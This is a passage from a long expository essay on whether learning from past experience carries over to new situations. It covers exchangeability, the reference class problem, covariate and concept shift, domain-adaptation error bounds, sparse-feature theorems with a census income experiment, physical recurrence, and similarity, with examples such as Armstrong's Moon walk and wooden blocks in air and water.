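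De Finetti proved the converse for infinite sequences. If someone regards such a sequence as exchangeable, their probabilities are exactly those of a person who thinks that every result comes independently from one distribution but is unsure which. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) calls the two assumptions logically equivalent. The converse can fail if the sequence could not go on for ever. If Anna draws both balls from a bag that holds one red and one black, the two orders are equally probable, but two reds are impossible. Independent draws from one distribution, known or unknown, could not make each colour equally likely and also rule out two reds.

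For de Finetti, exchangeability is a judgement a person makes about a sequence. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) stresses that he did not think rationality required anyone to make it. Someone who doesn't know that the dice were switched may well regard Monday's and Tuesday's throws as exchangeable, while someone who knows will not, because a five followed by a six is five times as probable as the reverse. Both people are coherent, even though the dice are the same for each.

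Situations are not exchangeable just because the same physical laws govern them. If Armstrong were weighed in his suit and backpack, first on the Moon and then in Texas, the readings would almost certainly be 60 pounds and then 360. The reverse order would be absurd, so nobody who knows where he will be can treat the two weighings as exchangeable. Yet the same law of gravity holds in both places and explains why the weights differ.

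De Finetti also studied *partial exchangeability*, in which a person treats cases as interchangeable within a kind but not between kinds. Armstrong's steps on the Moon might form one kind and his steps in Texas another. He could still learn something about each kind from the other, which de Finetti saw as a form of reasoning by analogy. Partial exchangeability describes most people's view of the world better than full exchangeability does, but somebody has to decide what the kinds are.

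### One person's chance of surviving a year

That decision can change a probability a great deal. Suppose Maria is 70, has heart failure, lives in a seaside town, and wants to know her chance of surviving the next year. In this made-up example, 98% of people her age survive a year, as do 85% of people with her illness and 99% of people in her town. All three figures may be accurate, but each gives Maria a different chance, which is known as the *reference class problem*.

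An obvious solution is to use only people who share all three characteristics, but the three percentages don't determine what proportion of those people survive, so someone would have to count them separately. If there are only five and four survived last year, the estimate is 80%, based on very little evidence. The class could be narrowed further by Maria's income, doctor and surname. With enough details it contains only Maria, and the proportion who survive will be either 0% or 100%. A broader class provides more data but leaves out more of the details relevant to her case. The broadest class contains every situation that anyone ever meets, and the proportion of those that people survive gives Maria almost no information about her heart.

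Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as a problem for people who identify probability with frequency. The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possible cases, so the probability of rolling a six is 1/6 if the cases are the die's six faces, but 1/2 if they are "six" and "not six". Those who think of probability as a physical tendency have to say what has the tendency, which might be Maria's body or her body together with her doctor and her town. If probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, someone has to decide which evidence is relevant. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, adds that it is unclear how to do this without using probabilities.

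If probabilities are degrees of belief, Maria can adopt any probability that is consistent with her others, but she has no rule for choosing among them. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they avoid the reference class problem by giving up the guidance that people want from probability. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who treats a probability as a degree of belief about one patient still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it.

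Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional from the start. Maria then has one probability of surviving given her age and another given her illness, and the two don't contradict each other because they are conditional on different facts. He concedes that she still has to decide which one to act on. The Mentaculus would assign a probability given each condition she might choose, but Weslake thinks the reference class problem arises there too. If a well-tested medical regularity gave Maria one probability and the Mentaculus gave her another, he would use the medical one, because the regularity is evidence about how the universe began.

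*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reports that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across a large number of individuals, but can't solve it for any one individual.

### What "the distribution of everything" excludes

Step 2 is true if it means that all situations belong to one layout, or to one population that contains everything. One probability distribution may also cover every possible history. But the argument works only if an agent's past and future situations have the same distribution, and that doesn't follow from any of these claims.

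Lewis measured how informative a statement is by the possibilities it excludes. "This sentence comes from the distribution of UN documents" makes some kinds of sentence likely and others, such as a request for help with a text message, very unlikely. "This situation comes from the distribution of everything" excludes nothing, because whatever happened would fit it. Putting Arjovsky's UN documents and users' requests into one pool doesn't change the accuracy of a translation program that gets 95% of the documents and 70% of the requests right. The requests are still out-of-distribution relative to the documents.

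Step 3 has a related difficulty, because it refers to "the" distribution behind an agent's experience. Armstrong's experience included decades of walking on Earth and far less time rehearsing in simulated lunar gravity. His walk on the Moon was well out-of-distribution relative to his ordinary walks but much less so relative to the rehearsals, and physics does not determine which comparison to make.

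## One world, unevenly sampled

Suppose that step 2 is right after all, and that a single distribution *P* gives a probability to every situation any agent could meet. No agent learns from a fair sample of it. People learn from the places where they live, in the century they were born into, with the senses and instruments they happen to have. With *x* for the input and *y* for the outcome, as before, an agent's past examples come from

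*P*(*x*, *y* | conditions of past experience),

and the cases it faces now come from

*P*(*x*, *y* | conditions now).

Both are slices of *P*. A slice consists of the cases that meet a condition, with their probabilities scaled up so that they add up to one. For a fair die, the condition "the number is even" leaves two, four and six, each with a probability of a third, and "the number is odd" leaves one, three and five. The two slices come from the same die but have no case in common.

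According to step 3, a situation is new only if it comes from a distribution other than the one behind the agent's experience. The agent's examples came from a slice, which is itself a probability distribution. So a situation can be new by step 3 even if step 2 is true, and step 4 doesn't follow. The defender can avoid this by insisting that the distribution behind the agent's experience is the whole of *P*, but that doesn't give someone who has seen only the even throws any data about the odd ones.

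Statisticians describe biased samples in the same way. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey introduces a variable *v* that equals 1 if a case gets into the training data and 0 if it doesn't. The training distribution is then

*P*(*x*, *y* | *v* = 1) = *P*(*v* = 1 | *x*, *y*) × *P*(*x*, *y*) ÷ *P*(*v* = 1).

One of his examples is an observer who stands beside a motorway and measures the speed of passing cars. Suppose that at any moment half the cars on the road are doing 60 miles an hour and half are doing 90. Three fast cars pass the observer for every two slow ones, so the recorded average is 78 miles an hour, while the average on the road is 75. Every measurement is correct, but the observer's position makes fast cars more likely to enter the sample, and standing there for longer wouldn't change that.

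### Covariate shift and concept shift

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test joint distributions of *x* and *y*. Such a shift can break either of the two equalities that machine-learning theorists usually assume.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule that links them to the outcome does not. Storkey's example is a doctor who predicts from people's smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke heavily. If we ignore secondhand smoke, the ban doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits, so the old predictions still hold.

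In *concept shift*, the rule linking observed features to outcomes changes. A *feature* is a measured property that a learner can use. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) mentions programs that predict from a household's attributes whether it receives food stamps. American states have different eligibility rules, so two households with the same attributes can have different outcomes if they live in different states.

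Covariate shift is harmless to a learner that has found the right rule, but many learners have found only an approximation. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*², the training examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The best line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. At *x* = 3, the same rule still holds and gives 9, but the line gives about 2.8 because it was a good approximation only in the range of the examples.

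The distinction between the two kinds of shift also depends on the slices having cases in common. A training distribution determines the probability of *y* given *x* only for values of *x* that can occur in training. For any other *x*, any probability is consistent with the training distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is therefore undefined when the supports don't match, and no amount of data can estimate it. Their replacement pairs each training case mainly with test cases close to it, then compares the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite answer, but only after someone chooses how to measure closeness.

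### A block of wood in two fluids

A one-litre wooden block with a density of 600 kg/m³ has a mass of 0.6 kg. If someone lets go of it in a fluid, the net upward force is

*F* = (density of fluid − density of block) × volume × *g*,

where *g* is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. Air has a density of about 1.2 kg/m³, so the force in air is (1.2 − 600) × 0.001 × 9.81, or about 5.9 newtons downwards. In water, at 1,000 kg/m³, it is (1,000 − 600) × 0.001 × 9.81, or about 3.9 newtons upwards. One law of buoyancy covers both cases.

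A learner might watch ten thousand wooden blocks released in air and record the size and density of each. The rule "released blocks fall" would hold for every block, but it would fail for all of them if they were released at the bottom of a lake.

Whether that is covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features *x* includes, even though the lake and the blocks are the same in both cases. If *x* describes only the block, it is concept shift, because identical values of *x* now lead to the opposite outcome. If *x* also includes the density of the fluid, it is covariate shift, because that input has risen from 1.2 to 1,000 while the rule has stayed the same.

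A defender of the shared-distribution argument can make something of this. With every relevant variable included, the rule is always constant, so concept shift appears only when somebody has left something out. Reddy and colleagues' analysis supports the reply. They write *U* for an unobserved factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome. The distribution of *x* and *y* for a given value of *U* stays the same everywhere, but some values of *U* become more common and others rarer. That one change can alter the inputs, the outcomes and the apparent rule between them all at once. For the blocks, *U* is the fluid, and

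*P*(falls | block) = *P*(falls | block, air) × *P*(air | block) + *P*(falls | block, water) × *P*(water | block).

The law of buoyancy fixes *P*(falls | block, air) at 1 and *P*(falls | block, water) at 0. Only the proportions of air and water differ between the slices. If 90% of all releases in history happen in air and the rest in water, the probability of falling over the whole of *P* is 90%, which is too low for air and far too high for water.

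The reply is correct about the world, but it doesn't help the learner. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the constancy is missing from the observed data because *U* is unobserved. Recording *U* doesn't help either if its value never changes. Suppose the learner measures the density of the fluid ten thousand times and gets 1.2 kg/m³ every time. "Blocks always fall", "blocks fall if they are denser than the fluid" and "blocks fall unless the fluid is denser than 5,000 kg/m³" all fit every row of data, and they would still fit after ten million more rows from the same air.

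A learner with a sensitive balance could find evidence of the law in air alone. The density of air falls from about 1.29 kg/m³ at freezing point to 1.16 on a hot day, which changes the force on the block by about 0.0013 newtons, or 0.02% of its weight. The learner could detect that change and guess the law, but would then have to trust it for a fluid about 800 times as dense as any they had tried. A learner who recorded only whether the block fell or rose would miss the change.

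Armstrong's experience of gravity had a similar gap. Gravity varies by only about half a per cent over the Earth's surface, so in decades of walking he had learned almost nothing about how walking depends on it. The rehearsals in simulated lunar gravity were useful because they varied a condition that is nearly constant in ordinary life.

### Pooling examples and comparing them

Step 4 suggests pooling more examples. This works for the blocks if the collection includes some releases in water and records which ones they were. If nobody recorded the fluid, the learner can conclude the opposite of the truth from the pooled examples.

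Suppose inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with outcomes 11, 12 and 13 in one town, and inputs 11, 12 and 13 go with outcomes 1, 2 and 3 in another. Within each town, the outcome rises by one whenever the input does, but a straight line fitted to all six points slopes steeply down. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues produced it in a simulation in which a hidden factor had a different average in each environment. A model given only the pooled inputs learned the wrong direction. Giving it summary statistics for each case's environment, such as the average input, corrected the direction. Adding a feature with information about the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

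Arjovsky also recommends keeping the sources of data apart, so that a learner can look for relationships that hold in all of them. He imagines a program trained to recognise cows and camels from photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels in deserts. It fails on cows on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass differs between the two. Cows have the same shape in both countries, so comparing the two collections gives a reason to classify by shape.

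He works out a simpler version with numbers. A feature *x*₁ influences the outcome *y*, and *y* influences a second feature *x*₂:

- *y* = *x*₁ + noise
- *x*₂ = *βy* + noise

Here *x*₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1, and *β* differs between environments. In the first training environment *β* is 10, so *x*₂ is close to ten times the answer. The best linear predictor for that environment gives *x*₂ a weight of 10/101 and *x*₁ a weight of 1/101. Its average squared error is about 0.01, compared with 1 for a predictor that uses *x*₁ alone. If *β* is −200 in the test, the same predictor's answers have the wrong sign and are about twenty times too large.

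A second training environment, with *β* = 20, reveals the problem in advance. The weight needed to predict *y* from *x*₂ alone drops from about 0.10 in the first environment to 0.05 in the second, while the weight for *x*₁ alone is 1 in both. A learner can discover from this that *x*₂ is unreliable, even though it is the better predictor in both training environments.

However, comparing sources reveals only what varied between them. If the blocks in both collections were all released in air, "released blocks fall" holds in both, and the comparison can't show whether it holds elsewhere. Discarding whatever varies can also throw away useful information. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison by Nastl and Hardt on 16 datasets, in which models that used every available feature beat models restricted to likely causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new settings. Their explanation is that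 a feature that doesn't cause the outcome may still carry information about an unobserved cause.

### A limit on the error

Learning often carries over from one slice to another, and theorists have tried to say when. A well-known result appears in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any rule the learner might choose, its error on the test distribution is no greater than the sum of three quantities:

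- the rule's error on the training distribution;
- how different the two sets of inputs look to rules of the kind the learner can choose;
- the combined error, on training and test together, of the single best rule of that kind.

Any two rules that the learner could choose disagree with each other at some rate on the training inputs and at some rate on the test inputs. The second quantity in the sum is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the right answers for the test cases, and a further term allows for error in that estimate. They can't estimate the third quantity without some of those answers.

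Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its existing customers' email and wants to use it for a new customer. The filter misclassifies 5% of the old email. The rate at which any two candidate filters disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the old email and the new. The best single filter for both would misclassify 2% of each. The filter's error for the new customer is then at most 5 + 10 + 2 + 2, or 19%.

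For the blocks, the limit is useless whichever features someone chooses. If *x* describes only the block, the two sets of inputs are identical and the second quantity is zero. But every rule that is right about a block in air is wrong about it in water, so the third quantity, the best single rule's combined error, is 100%. If *x* includes the fluid, a single rule is right about everything and the third quantity is zero. But "blocks always fall" and "blocks fall if they are denser than the fluid" never disagree in air and always disagree in water, so the second quantity is 100% and the total is unchanged.

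A learner can also fail when the rule stays constant and the training and test inputs look alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) places six training cases and six test cases alternately along a line. The right answer is 0 for all the training cases and 1 for all the test cases. No position on the line has two right answers, so this counts as covariate shift. The learner may choose any cut-off and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. One cut-off is perfect for the training cases and another for the test cases, and any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set. Yet every cut-off that fits the training cases is wrong about at least five of the six test cases. The result would barely change if each distribution gave a very small probability to the other's cases, so a technical overlap in support doesn't solve the problem.

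This example uses an artificial rule that nobody would expect to find in nature, but it shows that "the same rule holds everywhere" is too weak an assumption by itself. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that, for covariate shift in general, guarantees require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

### Agreement on the features that matter

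The sum of three quantities can also be far too pessimistic. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a neural network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs. By chance, the top-left pixel was red in every training photograph. The network then gets a photograph with a yellow pixel there.

Nobody seriously expects it to fail. But the training photographs fit two rules equally well, "answer according to the animal" and "answer according to the animal, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow". Like the two rules about blocks, these always give the same answer in training and opposite answers in the test. The second quantity in Ben-David and colleagues' sum is therefore 100% again, and we can't use the sum to tell a stray pixel from a change of fluid. Aaronson and colleagues compare the puzzle to one about the made-up colour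 "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946.

They propose that learning carries over when the rules are *sparse*, meaning that they use few features, and the two distributions agree on those features. Suppose each case has *n* features, the true rule uses at most *k* of them, and the learner considers only rules that also use at most *k*. Let *d* measure how flexible those rules are. More exactly, *d* is the largest number of cases that rules on a fixed set of *k* features could label in every possible way. Then, leaving out constant and smaller logarithmic factors, about

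(*d* + *k* log *n*) ÷ *ε*

training examples are enough. With that many, it is very likely that every rule under consideration that fits all the examples will have an error rate of at most *ε*, on the training distribution and also on any test distribution that matches it on the features used by the true rule or the learned one.

The proof starts from the fact that whether the learned rule is right in a given case depends only on the features that it or the true rule uses. If each combination of those features is equally common in training and in the test, the learned rule is wrong equally often in both. A standard theorem about learning within one distribution then gives the number of examples needed. The cases can differ in every other way, so the guarantee can hold even if the two distributions have no complete case in common, as with the red-pixel and yellow-pixel photographs.

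The term *k* log *n* comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with the number of features. With *k* = 10, it is about 69 for a thousand features and 138 for a million.

Aaronson and colleagues show that a learner can fail even when the training and test distributions agree on the features that the true rule uses. Suppose that the true answer is the first feature, which is 0 or 1, and that the second feature is 0 throughout training. A learner might settle on the rule "answer 1 if exactly one of the two features is 1", which is right about every training example. If the second feature is 1 throughout the test, this rule is always wrong, even though the first feature is distributed exactly as before.

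So whether a test is unfamiliar in a way that matters can depend on which features of its examples the learner uses. Two networks could learn from the same cat and dog photographs, one using only the animal and the other also using the corner pixel. On yellow-pixel photographs, the guarantee covers only the first network. Step 3 can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on where the photographs came from.

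Limiting the number of features helps with the pixel. If the animal counts as one feature and the learner may use only one, it can't represent the rule that swaps the answers. The limit doesn't help in the same way with Arjovsky's cows, because "green background" is one feature, just as "cow shape" is. A learner that sees cows only on grass and camels only on sand could choose either. The theorem is still correct about a learner that chooses the background. For that learner, it requires shape and background to go together as often in the test as in training, and photographs of cows on beaches break that condition.

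A more general version of the theorem allows the match to be imperfect. Let *r* be the lowest ratio of training frequency to test frequency among the combinations of relevant features that are reasonably common in the test. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of roughly 1/*r*. Suppose that 1% of the training releases and all of the test releases happen under water, with the same mix of blocks in both. Then *r* is 0.01, and the learner needs somewhat more than a hundred times as many examples. If no training releases happen under water, *r* is zero, and the theorem does not apply however many examples in air the learner has. By this measure, adding a few releases in water helps more than adding any number in air.

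### Incomes in California and Texas

In an appendix, Aaronson and colleagues try the idea on data from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2024. They trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested the models on Texans. They kept only people in the thirty occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They split categories such as occupation into separate yes-or-no columns, which gave each person 711 columns of data. Only 287 of those came from the features usually used for this task.

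The models add up weighted columns, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. The number of columns in use ranges from a few under a strong penalty to almost all under a weak one. The accuracy figures below count the groups with incomes above and below $50,000 equally, and the California figures are for people left out of the training data.

| Columns in use (average) | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Texas |
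|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 made almost no difference in California but lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in Texas. A researcher with only the Californian data would have had no warning of the drop in Texas. But accuracy rose in both states as the first hundred or so columns were added, so the best models in Texas were far from the sparsest.

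The experimenters also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the two states. At around a hundred columns, the models began to use columns that differed more, and accuracy in Texas began to fall. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem is about how often combinations of features occur, and the experimenters compared one column at a time. Nobody knows which features the true rule for incomes uses, either, so the experimenters describe the result as an association between sparsity and performance. The result also comes from a single pair of states.

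### Where the features come from

The theorem assumes that the learner's data is already divided into features. That is reasonable for census data, because somebody designed the questionnaire, but much less so for photographs. A cat can appear anywhere in the frame, so no small set of pixels determines whether the picture shows one, and a rule that uses only "the animal" would need a great many pixels. Arjovsky makes the same criticism of methods that search for a reliable subset of the inputs.

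Aaronson and colleagues address part of the problem with a second version of the theorem, in which the rule may depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs instead of a few of the inputs themselves. The result no longer depends on the choice of axes used to describe the data, which matters because the first layer of a neural network typically computes weighted sums of its inputs. But the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm. For a photograph described by a million numbers, that could replace a term of about 138 with one of a million or more.

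Weighted sums of pixels still can't represent a cat's shape, which stays the same when the cat moves across the picture. The theorem can apply to shape only if an earlier stage, such as the lower layers of a network or an animal's visual system, has turned the pixels into features that include shape. That stage must also produce the same features from the new photographs as from the old ones.

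## Repetition, similarity and the level of description

Two photographs of a cat differ in nearly every pixel. They count as pictures of the same thing only if the viewer ignores most of those differences. Anyone who claims that a situation has or hasn't happened before also has to decide which differences to ignore.

### Occurrences and kinds

An *occurrence* is an event with a place and a date, such as Armstrong's first step on the Moon. A *kind* is something that many occurrences can belong to, such as stepping onto dust. No occurrence can happen twice, because even a second step that matched Armstrong's atom for atom would be another occurrence. The claim that nothing ever happens twice is therefore trivially true of occurrences, even in a universe that repeated itself perfectly. Kinds can repeat, and how often they do depends on how narrow they are.

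Thalmann and Schulz (2025) begin a review of human generalisation by remarking that people never observe the same object in the same circumstances twice, yet easily recognise it. The psychologist Roger Shepard, quoted in *Universal law of generalization*, thought that every theory of learning needed a law of generalisation because "we never encounter exactly the same total situation twice". If a kind of situation is defined so narrowly that it specifies the position of every molecule, an agent will almost certainly never meet two situations of that kind, and in Cortês and Smolin's model of unique events it never could. A description as broad as "matter in motion" covers every situation anyone has ever been in.

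Suppose an agent only ever sees black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of the 10,000 pixels can be black or white, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, possible images. If the agent had seen a different image every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, it would have seen roughly one in 10²⁹⁹³ of the possible images.

Suppose someone divides each image into square blocks and records only whether at least half the pixels in each block are black.

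| Blocks per image | Possible descriptions | Time to see them all, at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (every pixel) | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 10³⁰⁰³ years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10²² years |
| 25 | about 34 million | about 13 months |
| 4 | 16 | 16 seconds |

Every row of the table uses the same images. With four blocks, a repeat is certain by the seventeenth image. With 25 blocks, the first repeat would come after about two hours on average if all the descriptions were equally likely.

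The figure of 10³⁰¹⁰ also exaggerates how much variety anyone would notice. Nearly all of those images look like the static on an untuned television, and most people would say they had seen it before.

Tiny differences sometimes matter. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book of 1,312,000 characters. For each book, the library has over 30 million others that differ from it in a single character. Someone reading a novel would treat these as copies of one book with a misprint, but in a drug reference the same kind of misprint might change a dose.

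### Waiting for a state to come back

For some physical systems, a theorem published by Henri Poincaré in 1890 guarantees that even the most narrowly defined kinds of situation repeat. *Recurrence Theorems* (Wallace 2013) begins with a simple version. Suppose a system has only *N* possible states and its rule is one-to-one, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. A list of the starting state and the *N* states that follow it has *N* + 1 entries, so some state appears more than once. The first state to reappear must be the starting state. If it were a later one, the system would have reached it from two different states, which the rule forbids.

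The theorem needs both conditions. A system with infinitely many states can keep moving on to new ones. If the rule isn't one-to-one, the system can leave a state and never return to it. In the Game of Life, for example, a single live cell on an empty grid dies at the next step, and the grid stays empty.

Particles can have infinitely many positions and velocities, so Poincaré's theorem uses volume instead of the number of states. If the states available to a system fill a finite volume, and the laws of motion preserve volume, then a system starting in almost any state will eventually return arbitrarily close to it, though it may never return exactly. Gas in a sealed box meets these conditions, but a particle flying through empty space doesn't, because it can go on for ever. Wallace also gives Newtonian gravity as an exception, since bodies that fall towards each other can gain speed without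 limit.

Zermelo, in *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat* (1896), used Poincaré's recurrence theorem to argue that entropy can't always increase, because it would have to fall again whenever an earlier state returned. Boltzmann replied that such a return would take too long for anyone to observe. He estimated how long every molecule in a cubic centimetre of air would take to return to within about a ten-millionth of a centimetre of its original position, with nearly its original velocity. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives his estimate as about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ seconds, a number with about 10¹⁹ digits.

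*Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* quotes a comparison with insurance from Boltzmann's lectures. Over such enormous times, every building in a large country would occasionally burn down on the same day by chance, yet insurance companies ignore this possibility and do quite well.

Yet a thermometer and a pressure gauge in the same air would give the same readings from one second to the next. Boltzmann compared this to throwing a die 6,000 times. Any one sequence of results is as improbable as 6,000 ones in a row, but a vast number of sequences contain about a thousand of each face. The exact sequence thrown is therefore almost certainly one that nobody has ever seen, even though its totals are what anyone would expect.

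Physicists don't know whether the universe as a whole recurs. In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) explain that this depends on whether its quantum state has finitely or infinitely many dimensions. If the number is finite, the state changes like a set of clock hands, each turning at its own steady rate. Hands that take two, three and five hours to go round all return to their starting positions every 30 hours. If the ratios between the rates can't be written as fractions of whole numbers, the hands return only approximately, and usually after a much longer time. Carroll and colleagues examine the case in which the universe's whole history repeats exactly, but they can't yet say how such a state would correspond to space and matter.

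Page (1994), in *Information Loss in Black Holes and/or Conscious Beings?*, calculated a recurrence time of 10^(10^(10^(10^2.08))) for a black hole with the mass of the visible universe, sealed in a rigid box. He gave the unit as "Planck times, millenia, or whatever", because the choice of unit makes no noticeable difference to a number that large.

An exact recurrence of the universe could not make a situation familiar. Suppose everything returned to its state just before the Moon landing in July 1969. Armstrong's brain would return to its earlier state too, so he would have no memory of a previous landing. If he did remember one, his brain would be in a different state, and the recurrence would not be exact.

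### Copies in an infinite universe

Repetition might also occur across space. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin consider regions the size of the observable universe and follow each from the time when space became transparent to light. They divide a region's history into small cells of space and time, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. Quantum mechanics limits how fine these divisions can be. With one quantity, the number of possible histories is the number of bins raised to the power of the number of cells, so ten bins and three cells would allow 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, histories. Their upper estimate for a region like ours is finite, at about *e* to the power 10²⁴⁴.

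They add that most versions of inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast in its first moments, predict infinitely many such regions. If there are infinitely many regions but only finitely many possible histories, at least one history must occur infinitely often.

To show that *our* history repeats, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* adds that the regions develop independently and that each possible history has a probability above zero. So with probability 1, every possible history occurs infinitely often. Somewhere there would be regions with duplicates of every object in ours. The duplicates would be separate occurrences of the same kind, however narrowly anyone defined that kind.

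*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) estimates the distance to an identical copy of our observable universe. A region of that size has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons at temperatures below 100 million degrees. If each of those places can be full or empty, there are 2 to the power 10¹¹⁵ arrangements, and a search for a match would have to cover roughly that many regions. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the distance, measured in region widths, is roughly the cube root of the number of regions. With only ten places, for example, there would be 1,024 arrangements, and 1,024 regions would fit into a cube about ten regions wide. With 10¹¹⁵ places, the distance is about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres.

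A copy of a single person should be nearer, at about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres. Tegmark thinks the nearest one is probably much closer, because planets form and life evolves elsewhere too.

All this depends on assumptions that nobody has confirmed, and Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof". Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that space may not be infinite, and that the count of histories leaves out the extreme densities inside black holes and at the Big Bang. They also point out that histories in classical physics can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so infinitely many planets could each have a different history. That seems right for exact copies. But they also argue that near-copies have zero probability because they occupy a finite part of an infinite space of possible histories. This would follow only if probability were spread evenly over the whole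 space, which it need not be. A bell curve extends over an infinite range, but 68% of its probability lies within one standard deviation of the average.

Even if the copies exist, Armstrong could not have learned anything from them, because no signal from such a distance could have reached him. An exact copy of him would have rehearsed in identical simulators and never set foot on a moon, so it would have been no better prepared. If some other copy had landed years earlier, he still could not have drawn on its experience.

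Knowing that there are copies wouldn't have helped him either. Their histories match his up to some moment and can then diverge in every way physics permits. Garriga and Vilenkin observe that whenever someone narrowly escapes an accident, people with the same past have been less lucky in other regions. The statement that everything possible happens somewhere rules out no possible outcome, and neither does "this situation comes from the distribution of everything".

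### What any two things have in common

A situation doesn't need to repeat exactly to be familiar; resembling earlier ones might be enough. But the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that resemblance can't be measured by counting the properties two situations share. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that, by that count, a duckling has as much in common with a swan as two swans have with each other.

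Take four situations: the Moon walk (M), a rehearsal in simulated lunar gravity (R), a walk in Texas (T) and breakfast (B). Every property picks out the class of situations that have it. "Takes place on Earth", for example, picks out R, T and B. Each situation can be in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes, counting the empty one.

To find the classes that contain both M and R, put those two in and let T and B each be in or out. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 classes. The same reasoning applies to any other pair:

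| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| Moon walk and rehearsal | MR, MRT, MRB, MRTB |
| Moon walk and breakfast | MB, MBR, MBT, MRTB |

Any two of the four situations share exactly 4 of the 16 classes, so by this measure the Moon walk was as similar to breakfast as to the rehearsal. With *n* situations, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

The ugly duckling theorem treats all classes alike, even "is a Moon walk or a breakfast", which most people would agree isn't a proper property. Somebody therefore has to decide which classes count, and that decision determines which situations are classed as similar. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's puzzle about "grue".

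A list of ordinary properties has the same problem. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on without end. Their differences can be listed endlessly too, so anyone can make the two seem more alike or more different by choosing which list to extend.

Goodman had already drawn the general conclusion in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which has appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone adds in what respect. Armstrong's comparison of lunar dust to powdered charcoal was accurate about how the dust stuck to his boots, but lunar dust does not burn as charcoal does. Counting only the important respects doesn't solve the problem, because importance, Goodman wrote,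 is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest.

### Respects that have consequences

One reply is that some classes are *natural kinds*, whose members share many properties for a common reason. All pure silver has the same atomic structure, so it all melts at about 962 °C. Someone who has measured the melting point of one sample can therefore predict that of the next. An arbitrary class, such as one that groups breakfast with the Moon walk, doesn't support predictions of this kind.

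Natural kinds rule out many silly classes, but several may remain for the same object, and which one is relevant depends on the question being asked. Diamond belongs with graphite if the question is what it turns into when it burns, since both are carbon, but with sapphire if the question is whether it will scratch glass.

Shepard's law of generalisation starts from such a question. In his 1987 paper, a bird that has eaten one earthworm comes across another that looks slightly different, and must judge whether it is also good to eat. Shepard supposed that the animal treats the first worm as belonging to a region of worms with the same consequence, without knowing how large that region is or where its edges are.

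Suppose that the first worm is 10 centimetres long and only length matters. If edible worms cover a range of lengths *w* centimetres wide, and that range is equally likely to lie in any position that includes 10, then a worm that differs by *d* centimetres is also edible with probability

1 − *d*/*w* if *d* is less than *w*, and 0 otherwise.

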